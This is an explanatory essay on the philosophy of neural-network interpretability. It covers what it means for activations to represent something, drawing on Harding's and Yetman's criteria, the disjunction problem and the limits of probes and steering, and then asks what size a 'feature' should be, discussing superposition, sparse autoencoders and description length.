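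Suppose a network processes 1,000 pictures. Dogs appear in 480 of them, horses in poor light appear in 20, and the other 500 show neither. One internal state is active for every dog and every dimly lit horse, and for nothing else. A picture chosen at random has a 48 per cent chance of showing a dog, which is an uncertainty of 0.999 bits. If the state is inactive, there is no dog, so no uncertainty remains. If it is active, the chance of a dog is 480 in 500, or 96 per cent, and the remaining uncertainty is

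−(0.96 × log₂ 0.96) − (0.04 × log₂ 0.04) ≈ 0.242 bits.

The state is active for half the pictures, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.121 bits. The state therefore carries 0.999 − 0.121 = 0.878 bits of information about whether a picture shows a dog.

Many things that aren't representations also carry information. Mutual information is symmetrical, so if an internal state carries information about the presence of a dog, the presence of the dog carries just as much information about the state. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets but also about the ink available at the factory that printed it.

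Mutual information also requires something that varies. Harding points out that a single activation vector, considered alone, is a constant and so carries no mutual information about anything. The narrowest of the five cases has a similar problem. The Battle of Hastings took place in 1066 whatever the model is reading, so the fact has an entropy of 0 across inputs, and no activation can carry mutual information about it. To apply the measure, a researcher has to choose something that changes between inputs, such as the date of whichever battle the text mentions, but that is a relation between battles and dates, which is broader than one fact. Coding ability, at the other end of the scale, has the same problem because a model's ability stays the same across inputs. Whether a text contains code does vary, but that is a property of the text and not the model's ability to code.

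### Harding's criteria

Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it meets three criteria:

- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform a task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations for some input could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

She presents these as elements that many philosophical theories share, rather than as a strict definition. They always apply relative to a particular task, such as judging whether sentences are grammatical. She spends most of her paper turning them into experiments.

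To test for information, a researcher trains a probe and checks it on new inputs. The probe's average error gives a lower bound on the mutual information, so a successful probe shows that the information is present.

Testing whether the model uses the information is more demanding. The researcher changes the activations so that every probe that could plausibly resemble the network's own way of reading them becomes less certain about the property. Probes for other properties should give almost the same answers as before. The model's output must then get worse in a way that makes sense for the property. For example, suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If the researcher has removed the information about whether the subject is singular, both probabilities should move towards 50 per cent. A switch to 99 per cent for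 "was" would change the output without showing that the model had used this information.

To test for misrepresentation, the researcher looks at the model's mistakes. In the "waltzes" example, they would change the activations until the probes classified "waltzes" as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If BERT then gave the sentence a higher chance of being grammatical, the original activations had misrepresented the word.

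### Yetman's conditions

Yetman's account drops misrepresentation and the link to a particular task. A state represents a feature for a system if it meets four conditions:

- **Information:** the state carries information about the feature.
- **Exploitability:** the system can use this information.
- **Behaviour:** using it enables the system to behave robustly in ways related to the feature.
- **Role:** the state plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

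Yetman claims only that the four conditions are sufficient together, not that each is necessary. Behaviour is robust if small changes in the circumstances don't disrupt it. A map of Toronto represents the streets for a driver who finds her way by it. It doesn't represent the factory's ink, because nothing she does with the map relates to the ink. A driver who turns right out of habit whenever she is lost may behave as if she were following a rule, but her habit is a disposition, not a representation of the rule.

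Yetman contrasts representation with a look-up table, which stores an output for each input. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12. His main example of a network that does more is Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or what a board is. At best, 99.99 per cent of its moves were legal. When they retrained it without a quarter of the possible games, it still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time on ordinary games, including in positions it could not have memorised.

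Nanda and colleagues then trained a linear probe to read from the activations whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When they added a vector that changed one square from "yours" to "mine", the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Yetman concludes that the network represents the board. The case is strong because the probe and the intervention concern the same property, and the output changes as that property predicts. Nanda and colleagues also found that late in a game the model often chooses its move before it has computed the board. By then a move to nearly any empty square is legal, so the model can choose a legal move without using the representation.

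Yetman objects to Harding's tying of representations to a task because it makes them explain less. A map of Toronto explains how its owner can get between any two parts of the city, not just from the station to one shopping centre. But researchers usually test a state on only one or two tasks, and the results for an Othello board or a set of trivia questions may not extend to other tasks, so Harding's restriction keeps the conclusion closer to the evidence.

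He argues against the misrepresentation criterion on the grounds that an accurate representation can lead to failure and an inaccurate one to success. A driver who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, while a driver who never leaves the highways can use a map that is wrong about everything else. These examples show that misrepresentation doesn't always explain failure, but Harding requires only that misrepresentation be *possible*, and the second map meets that requirement because it misrepresents most streets. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also finds the criterion redundant, but for the narrower purpose of identifying a model's beliefs.

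The possibility of error helps distinguish representations from natural signs such as smoke, which carries information about fire but can't be wrong about it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that, on the philosopher Fred Dretske's notion of information, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. Mutual information has no such requirement, so the state in the example carries 0.878 bits about dogs even though it was also active for 20 horses. But we can't tell from this figure whether those 20 cases were errors.

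### Function and training

The philosopher Nicholas Shea gives a reason for calling some of a state's effects successes and others failures. He summarises representations as internal entities that stand in exploitable relations to the world and interact in internal processes, in the service of some task or function. The relation may be a correlation, as between smoke and fire, or a correspondence, as between a map and a city. Harding explains a task function as a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised.

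Earlier theories of this kind depended more heavily on evolution. The philosopher Donald Davidson posed a difficulty for them by imagining that lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally creates an exact copy of a man. This "Swampman" has no evolutionary history, so on those theories nothing in his head represents anything. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman would have no settled contents at first, but says Swampman could acquire them by interacting with the world and learning from the results. Training could likewise give a neural network representations by shaping it to use its states successfully.

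It is less clear which of a language model's tasks count. A model is trained to predict text, and often later to give helpful answers, but it may never have been trained specifically to complete lists of countries and capitals. Harding says it is unclear whether in-context learning counts as a process that stabilises a behaviour. If it doesn't, the function of the capitals vector has to come from the general benefit of recognising patterns in text, which leaves it more open exactly what the vector represents.

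### The disjunction problem

We would naturally say that the state in the example represents dogs and misrepresented 20 horses as dogs. But it was active for exactly the 500 pictures that showed either a dog or a dimly lit horse, so it carries 1 bit of information about that combined property, compared with 0.878 bits about dogs. If a state represents whatever it carries the most information about, this one represents "dog or dimly lit horse" and made no errors.

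The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and Landau and Keren also explain it with dogs and horses. The problem arises for any error, since one can always add whatever caused the error to the content. A related problem is deciding which cause in the chain the state represents. The dog reflects a pattern of light, which forms an image on the retina, and the state correlates with both of these as well as with the dog.

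The disjunction problem is partly about how broad a representation's content is, because correlation alone can't justify choosing "dog" over the broader "dog or dimly lit horse". It arises for the known-entity units in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues suggested that these units suppressed a refusal when the model wrongly credited Andrej Karpathy with a real paper by other people. The same activations were accurate if the units stand for "this name is familiar", but inaccurate if they stand for "I know enough to answer".

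According to theories based on function, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Landau and Keren emphasise that this depends on the later parts of the system that use the state, as well as on what causes it. Suppose later layers respond to the dog state by making "barks" and "leash" more likely. If a horse activates the state, the predictions will be bad, so the activation counts as an error and the content is "dog". If later layers use the state only to predict that something has four legs, a horse doesn't lead to bad predictions, and the content is closer to "four-legged animal". How specific the content is therefore depends on which distinctions affect how the network uses the state.

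For the known-entity units, this favours the reading "I know enough to answer", because the network uses them to determine whether it refuses. The Karpathy example would then be a misrepresentation. For the capitals vector, it would matter whether the later layers produce Canberra or Sydney for Australia.

A state's function doesn't always pick out a single thing that the state represents. If a writer mistakes a horse for a dog, a model trained to predict text should predict "dog" too, so the function of its "dog" state might be to indicate what the writer *calls* a dog. Harding cites Mollo and Millière's suggestion that later training gives language models tasks involving the world and not just text, which would favour the view that the state represents actual dogs. But if two properties always occurred together in training and led to the same predictions, the model's history can't show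 which of them the state represents.

### Limits of probes

Experiments can also fail to show whether a state meets the conditions. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021) warns that pitfalls in probing can lead to premature or incorrect claims. One is that a powerful probe may work out the answer itself. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt, where someone clever being able to follow the clues doesn't mean that you can. If a child can follow them, you probably can too, which is why researchers prefer small linear probes. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks filter out probes that could succeed by memorising their training examples. If a probe can learn randomly assigned labels, its success on the real ones is less impressive.

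Another check, *conditional probing*, measures how much usable information a state provides beyond a baseline, such as the word's identity. This matters because a probe might identify nouns from late-layer activations simply by recovering the word itself.

A small probe can still pick up the wrong property. Yetman describes an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true from false statements using the activations of a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. The probes were between 72.2 and 97.3 per cent accurate on six sets of statements, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of those statements, in some cases to below chance. The probes had probably learned a property that merely accompanied truth in the original sets.

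Yetman replies that a state correlated with truth still carries some information about truth. Similarly, neurons in the visual cortex respond directly to patterns on the retina, but the brain uses them to detect objects. This is a fair defence of the information condition, but it also shows how little that condition establishes. Whether a state represents truth or something correlated with truth must depend on how the network uses the state.

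A probe's failure is also weak evidence, because the information may be there in a form the probe can't read. When Li and colleagues labelled Othello squares as black, white or empty, only non-linear probes succeeded. A linear probe worked once Nanda and colleagues changed the colour labels to "mine" and "yours".

### Limits of interventions

Changing a state gives better evidence of whether the model uses it, but the absence of an effect can mislead. Removing a state the model uses may change nothing because another state has the same effect. Yetman suggests running the model repeatedly on the same input with different states removed, which is easy to do with a network.

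An intervention that has an effect may have changed more than the intended property. In Harding's example, an experimenter removes information about whether nouns are singular and unknowingly scrambles the model's analysis of the sentence's structure as well. The model would then choose the wrong verb for a different reason. Her test requires that other properties stay the same, but no one can train a probe for every other property, so researchers have to choose which to check. She suggests comparing the side effects with those of random changes of the same size. Williams and colleagues note that she also argues that iterative null-space projection, a popular method of removing what linear probes detect, can't distinguish the intended content from confounding content.

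Most steering experiments fall well short of this standard. They often change a state by a very large amount, as with the Golden Gate Bridge latent, and may put the network into conditions that never occur naturally. The results then show what the network does when the state is extreme, which may differ from what the state normally does. Steering can also be unreliable. In one model, pushing the H-Neurons harder reversed the effect. Averages can hide similar reversals, since a vector that helps on 60 inputs and harms on 40 will look useful on average.

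Researchers can instead test a whole explanation at once, with a method called causal abstraction. They write down a simple algorithm with named variables, match each variable to some part of the network, and change that part to see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The test can mislead if there is no limit on how complicated the matching rule can be. Suppose an algorithm first finds a country's capital and then writes it down, and a researcher looks for the variable "capital" in the first layer, which contains little more than the word "Egypt". The researcher can use a matching rule that looks up each country's capital. To set the variable to "Paris", the rule replaces the activations for "Egypt" with those for "France", and the model answers "Paris". The test succeeds even though the researcher's rule, rather than the first layer, supplied the link between countries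 and capitals.

Allowing only linear rules would prevent this, but it would also miss anything a network may store non-linearly. Harding treats linearity as a reasonable assumption that evidence can overturn. The choice of rule therefore has to rest on evidence about how later layers read the activations, which a successful match alone doesn't provide.

### Applying the accounts to the five cases

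No one has run Harding's full set of tests on any of the five cases. Yang and colleagues came closest to her test for misrepresentation in an experiment with ambiguous examples, where strengthening the signal for the right task corrected some of the model's wrong answers. Yetman says the Golden Gate Bridge latent appears to satisfy all four of his conditions, but he doesn't analyse it in detail.

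His account also covers only states that are supposed to fit the world, such as beliefs. It leaves out desires and instructions, which the world is supposed to fit. So the capitals vector qualifies as a record of what the examples have in common, but his conditions don't apply to it as an instruction to name a capital.

In the table, "yes" and "no" are judgements about the existing evidence.

| Case and candidate | Liberal usage | Harding | Yetman |
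|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: neurons more active on code | Yes: they have activations | No for the ability, which isn't a property of the input. "This text is code" might qualify | No for the ability: the model can exercise a skill without representing it |
| Hallucination: known-entity units | Yes: they lie between question and answer | No for hallucination. "I know enough to answer" is plausible, and could be wrong, but needs a correction test | No for hallucination. Probably yes for familiarity or knowledge, which affects refusals |
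| Naming capitals: the task signal | Yes: it is an encoding of the examples | Probably yes: it varies with the task, affects answers and can be wrong | Probably yes as a record of the examples. An instruction is outside the account |
| Golden Gate Bridge: the latent | Yes: it is part of the encoding | Partly: it carries information and affects output, but controlled removal and error remain untested | Yes in his judgement, though extreme steering is weak evidence of its normal role |
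| Hastings in 1066: the states active during recall | Yes: they are activations | Not for the single fact, which never varies. "The date of this battle" might qualify | Allows propositions as contents, but the fact must vary across the cases compared |

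## Whether there is a right size of unit

Even if a network represents dogs by any of the standards in the last section, it may be unclear how many representations it has. It could have one unit for dogs, a separate unit for each breed, or units for fur, snouts and leashes that are all active when a text is about a dog. Choosing between these requires some idea of what counts as a unit. Interpretability researchers usually call the unit a feature, but they have struggled to define it.

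### Definitions of a feature

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) called features "the fundamental unit of neural networks" and said they correspond to directions. They compared this to the nineteenth-century claim that the cell is the basic unit of living things. They meant their claim partly as an empirical one and partly as advice about how to study networks. Their glossary defines a feature as any function of the input that gives a single number, and a *meaningful* feature as one that responds to a property people can put into words, such as the presence of a curve. It defines a "representation" as the space formed by the activations of a whole layer, so a layer has one representation but many features.

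Two years later, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three working definitions and found a fault in each.

One definition counts any function of the input as a feature. This is too broad, because if "cat" and "car" are features, then so is "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of two features.

The second counts only properties that people can understand, but a network may learn properties that people don't understand yet. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold and might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist recognises at first.

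On the third definition, a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron to. Curve detectors qualify, since they appear in many vision models. Elhage and colleagues wrote their paper with this definition in mind, though they call it slightly circular. The greater difficulty is what they call superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In one of their small artificial networks, five features share a two-dimensional space by pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The directions interfere, but the network can still work if the features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues expect even extremely large networks to keep many features in superposition. Any particular feature should get its own neuron at some size, but the definition can't show whether a proposed feature is real if nobody has built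 a network that large, which they say is by far the more common situation.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses a looser definition. A concept is a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify in different contexts. A feature is a geometric structure in the activations, such as a direction or a curved surface, that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour related to it. This definition does not rely on an imaginary larger network, but it allows features for both "dog" and "greyhound", since both are distinct and reusable. Barez and colleagues also warn that a structure found in this way may be only one of many for the same concept.

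*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as any subspace of the activations, such as a line, a plane or something with more dimensions. Experiments are then needed to find out whether a particular feature means anything. Features are therefore easy to define, but a network has infinitely many of them, so the definition doesn't help count them.

### The case for natural units

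There is some evidence that networks have natural units. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that certain neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 detect curves. For instance, when they rotated an image of a curve, one neuron gradually became inactive and the neuron for the next orientation became active. The neurons in the next layer that used the curve detectors detected circles, spirals and other shapes containing curves. They also set weights by hand to detect curves, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

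"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" reports curve detectors in every serious vision model that was examined carefully. If this held for features in general, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features". They would then discover the right size of unit, as chemists did with the elements. But the paper calls its evidence anecdotal, and that evidence comes from a few simple visual features. Different networks may all need to detect curves and still represent politics or chess in different units.

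InceptionV1 also has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Superposition offers an explanation for such cases that is compatible with natural units. When a network has more units than neurons, several units may share a neuron. Peng and colleagues' theory of atoms is a more precise version of the same view.

### The variables of an algorithm

Another answer compares a trained network to a compiled computer program. A compiler turns a program that people can read into machine instructions, and a decompiler tries to recover the original. On this view, the network's units are the variables of the algorithm it runs. Lawrence Chan, who used to work in interpretability, says that researchers tend to give this answer when asked what a feature is.

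The view is attractive partly because it ties the number of units to how the network works. A researcher who has found the real variables should be able to predict what the network will do with unfamiliar inputs. The view also allows for units that a study of inputs and outputs would miss. Lewis Smith's example is a counter that records how many times a program has repeated a step. The counter is essential to the program, but it may not correspond to anything in the text the program reads or writes.

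However, a network may not run one clean algorithm, and the variables can be hard to identify even if it does. Chan describes a small network trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. He and his colleagues first concluded that its feed-forward layer multiplied sines and cosines of the inputs. They had checked every possible input, but hadn't explained how the layer did the multiplication. Chan later suggested that it approximated products by using squares:

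xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

A later analysis found that the layer was approximating an integral of trigonometric functions. The three accounts involve different intermediate steps for the same network and the same answers. As far as Chan knows, researchers have confidently identified true computational variables only in small networks trained on tasks like this.

He says that in practice researchers usually use "feature" in a less demanding sense, to mean a noticeable property of the input that the model represents and that an experimenter can manipulate with sensible results. He places the possible meanings on a spectrum. At one end, each unit is a memorised input. In the middle, each unit covers a class of inputs that the network treats alike. At the other end, each unit is a variable of the algorithm.

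### Red and blue eggs and cubes

Chan illustrates the spectrum with an imaginary model that looks at images of eggs and cubes, each either red or blue, and names the kind of object it sees. Researchers test it on twenty images. They could describe one of its layers in three ways:

- The layer has two directions, one for colour and one for shape. Each direction can be positive or negative, for red or blue and for cube or egg.
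- It has four directions, one for each kind of object.
- It has twenty directions, one for each image.

All three descriptions can correctly predict the model's output for the twenty images. Suppose there are five images of each kind. Identifying one of n equally likely possibilities takes log₂ n bits, so the descriptions compare as follows.

| Description | Directions in the dictionary | Active on each image | Bits to specify each image's activations |
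|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Four kinds of object | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Twenty images | 20 | 1 | about 4.3 |

The smallest dictionary has two directions. If we prefer few active directions, we can rule out that dictionary but can't choose between the other two. Preferring fewer bits rules out the twenty memorised images, but the first two descriptions still tie.

Counting the bits needed to describe the dictionary breaks the tie. If specifying a direction takes 100 bits, describing the dictionary and all twenty images takes 240 bits with two directions, 440 with four and about 2,086 with twenty. But the advantage of two directions over four is significant only when there are few images. With a million images, both descriptions would take about two million bits, and the extra 200 for the larger dictionary would hardly matter.

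The example becomes more complicated if other properties also affect the answer. In Chan's version, a furry surface makes the model slightly more likely to say that the object is a blue egg, and a translucent one makes it more likely to say a blue cube. The activations for the four kinds of object then no longer lie in a single plane, so two directions can't reproduce them exactly. An SAE might therefore learn four directions, even if colour and shape still explain most of what the model does. Chan thinks a researcher who kept enlarging the SAE might get two latents, then four and finally twenty.

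If the next layer uses colour and shape separately, the two-direction description gives the algorithm's variables. The four-way description would still be useful to someone testing the model. Software testers often divide inputs into classes that a program should treat alike, and test a few from each class. If the researchers can show that the model works similarly for all red cubes, they don't have to test every red cube.

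Memorising individual facts is sometimes appropriate. Chan's example is the birth dates of celebrities, which a network cannot work out from a rule. The date of the Battle of Hastings is similar. A network might therefore need a separate unit for one date but only a few general units for coloured shapes, in which case no single size would suit the whole network.

### Counting bits

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) turns the preference for fewer bits into a method for choosing between SAEs. It treats an SAE as a code for transmitting a model's activations. The description length is the number of bits needed to send the latents' activations and the dictionary. Among SAEs that reconstruct the model's activations equally well, the method selects the one with the shortest description length.

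They add that people should be able to understand each latent separately, because nobody could keep track of all the possible combinations of thousands of latents. The cost of a description is then the sum of the costs of its latents. If a latent is simply on or off, and is on with probability p, it costs

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per input. Applied to the eggs and cubes, this separates sparsity from description length. One SAE has a latent for red and another for cubes, so both are inactive for a blue egg. A second SAE has three latents, for red eggs, blue cubes and red cubes. The table compares them on two collections of images, one with equal numbers of each kind and one made up of 45 per cent red cubes, 45 per cent blue eggs, 5 per cent red eggs and 5 per cent blue cubes.

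| Images | Latents | Average number active | Bits per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | red, cube | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Equal numbers | red egg, blue cube, red cube | 0.75 | 2.43 |
| Mostly red cubes and blue eggs | red, cube | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Mostly red cubes and blue eggs | red egg, blue cube, red cube | 0.55 | 1.57 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues show that sparsity always favours latents that combine two properties, such as colour and shape, over separate latents for each, provided the properties sometimes occur together. Description length favours separate latents when images mix colours and shapes evenly, and combined latents when colour and shape are strongly correlated. They propose description length as a way to decide when feature splitting is worthwhile.

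But the two collections could come from the same network. If researchers photographed more red cubes, the preferred units could change even though the weights and algorithm stayed the same. Minimizing description length gives an efficient way to describe a set of activations, but that description may not match how later layers use them.

Description length rules out some extreme unit sizes. For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on each token, Ayonrinde and colleagues estimate a description length of 1,405 bits per token. Sending the model's 768 activations directly would take 5,376. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one latent was active at a time. Their formula gives about 2,006 bits for this, although they report 13,993. The SAE needs the fewest bits whichever figure is used, but the comparison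 favors the SAE because it reconstructs the activations only approximately, while the alternatives are exact.

SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits learned units of different sizes, even when adjusted to have the same reconstruction error. Narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small fragments of digits. Wide SAEs with few active latents learned something close to whole digits from the training data. The SAE with the shortest description was in between, and many of its latents represented pen strokes that could appear in several digits. This is encouraging because strokes are a sensible way to divide up handwriting, and the training did not specify them.

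Description length can also favour units of more than one size. Suppose half of all texts mention an animal, and half of those mention a bird. An SAE with one latent for birds and another for all other animals has 0.5 active latents on average and needs 1.62 bits per text. A code could instead record whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it is a bird. This code has 0.75 active units on average but needs only 1.5 bits. Description length therefore favours keeping "animal" as well as "bird", even though dividing animals into separate groups is sparser.

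The method also depends on how much error the researcher will accept. In Chan's example, a researcher who needs to know only the kind of object can ignore fur, but one who wants to reconstruct the activations exactly must account for it and will need more directions.

### Choosing a size for a purpose

If researchers have to choose how much error to accept, they might reasonably choose the size of the units too. Leask and colleagues recommend this after experimenting with SAEs of different sizes. They call the choice of dictionary size subjective and suggest trying several to see which suits the task. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) takes a similar approach to all the units interpretability researchers use. It calls them mediators, because the input affects the output through them, and argues that the appropriate kind depends on the study's goals.

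In much practical work, the right size of unit depends on the task. An engineer who wants to stop a model from revealing one person's address needs a unit narrow enough that changing it doesn't affect other addresses. An engineer who wants to detect whenever the model discusses private information needs a much broader unit. They can choose different sizes without either being wrong about the network.

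But a purpose can only help to choose between units that the network makes available. If the model stores all the addresses in a town together, they aren't separate units, even if the first engineer needs them to be. One unit may also be best for many purposes. Leask and colleagues don't rule this out, so their advice is partly a response to the limits of current tools. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* likewise encourages researchers to look for new kinds of mediator, including less linear ones.

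Joshi and colleagues raise a further worry about judging units by whether they work. A component that seems to control a behaviour in one test may fail to do so on different inputs, and a researcher who doesn't know why a unit worked can't tell when it will stop working.

### Starting from function

Smith doubts that researchers should begin by looking for units at all. He suggests that circuits may come first and that features are sometimes only a by-product of what the circuits do. He is criticising the view that a network first has features, which circuits then connect.

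His main argument is the same regress as in his chess knight example. Saying that a model understands Arabic text by activating an "Arabic" unit leaves open how the unit recognises Arabic. It might only check for Arabic letters, or it might depend on grammar, and these would be very different abilities.

Smith also found that the size of a unit can depend on how one examines it. In small language models called Pythia, he studied SAE latents that seemed to record whether a noun was singular or plural. That description fitted their role in the circuit he was examining, but on the texts that activated them most strongly, many of the latents seemed to stand for something more specific. A label based on those texts would have been too narrow to describe the latents' role in the circuit.

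In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident, and that a better title would have said the strong feature hypothesis *is* wrong. He now thinks the regress was probably always enough to refute versions of the hypothesis in which each unit has a single meaning that people can understand. He finds it more defensible to say that networks mostly compute with directions, whether or not those directions mean anything to us, but he is sceptical of that too. He still sees SAEs as useful for exploration and approximation, but not as a way to find a network's true variables.

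The regress shows that naming a unit doesn't explain how a network recognises something, but it leaves open whether networks have natural units. Olah and colleagues could accept the argument, since their case for curve detectors included how earlier neurons produce them and how later neurons use them. A unit can depend on the rest of the network and still be a unit, just as a heart is one organ even though its function depends on the rest of the body. Smith's argument is more damaging to the idea that a long enough list of labelled units would amount to an understanding of the network.

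### Units without names

The candidates so far, such as colour, cubes and dogs, all have ordinary names. If a network divides the world differently, perhaps none of them is the right size. Barez et al. and Joshi et al. both cite Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) on this possibility. A network may have a coherent, reusable unit that people have no word for, and we may need a new word to describe it.

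Olah and colleagues give a mild example. Some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to fine detail on one side of a small area and a smooth pattern on the other. The researchers hadn't expected these neurons and were confused at first, but then found that they help the network detect the edges of objects, particularly when the background is out of focus. The name "high-low frequency detector" is new, but the unit is easy enough to understand once someone has explained it, while other units may be much harder to describe.

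Researchers often judge a unit by whether it matches a familiar concept, and this affects how many units they count. A latent that responds to an odd mixture of texts might be a poor approximation to two real units, or it might be one unit that people describe as two in English. Barez and colleagues say that a concept needn't have a natural human description, but they use "feature" for the representation of a concept that people can interpret. By that definition, an unfamiliar unit could be a concept without having a feature.

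### What evidence would favour each view

If networks have natural units, different methods should find the same ones in different models. Smith suggests that enlarging an SAE should also eventually stop producing new divisions, but he knew of no evidence for this, even in small artificial networks. Ayonrinde and colleagues are slightly more positive, citing work in which a measure of information changed direction when the dictionary size matched the number of features built into artificial data. They saw a similar change with handwritten digits. Peng and colleagues' finding that many latents persist in larger dictionaries also gives some support to the idea of natural units. Olah and colleagues propose the harder test of using an artificial network to predict a feature that biologists haven't yet found in brains, then looking for it there.

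To show that units are variables of an algorithm, researchers would need to predict the effects of new interventions. In the network for eggs and cubes, they could measure the change in activations from blue eggs to red eggs and add it to the activations for a blue cube. If colour is a separate variable, the model should classify the cube as red. If the model has four unrelated units, the change should have little effect on cubes or produce an incoherent answer. The test would be more convincing if they had never used a red cube to find the directions.

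If the right size of unit depends on the purpose, no single size should be best for every task. Wide dictionaries might be better for removing individual facts, for example, and narrow ones for monitoring broad topics. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* calls for standard tests that would allow such comparisons. If one size consistently did best on very different tasks, that would suggest that the right size is a property of the network.

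Smith's view would gain support if researchers could explain an ability from the weights without finding any stable units for the things it involves, or if the same direction often played different roles in different circuits. He accepts that a structure that has a clear function but doesn't fit the model of single directions would count against the strong hypothesis. The circular arrangement of the days of the week is one known case, but a circle is still a definite structure, so it counts against single directions more than against units in general.

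Some disagreements may remain even after such tests. Joshi and colleagues point out that evidence often narrows the possibilities to several explanations that all fit. Politeness and formality posed this problem earlier, because they always occurred together. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but holding a magnet nearby reveals the difference. Researchers who can't decide between one unit and two may need a new kind of intervention, and they can't know in advance whether one exists.
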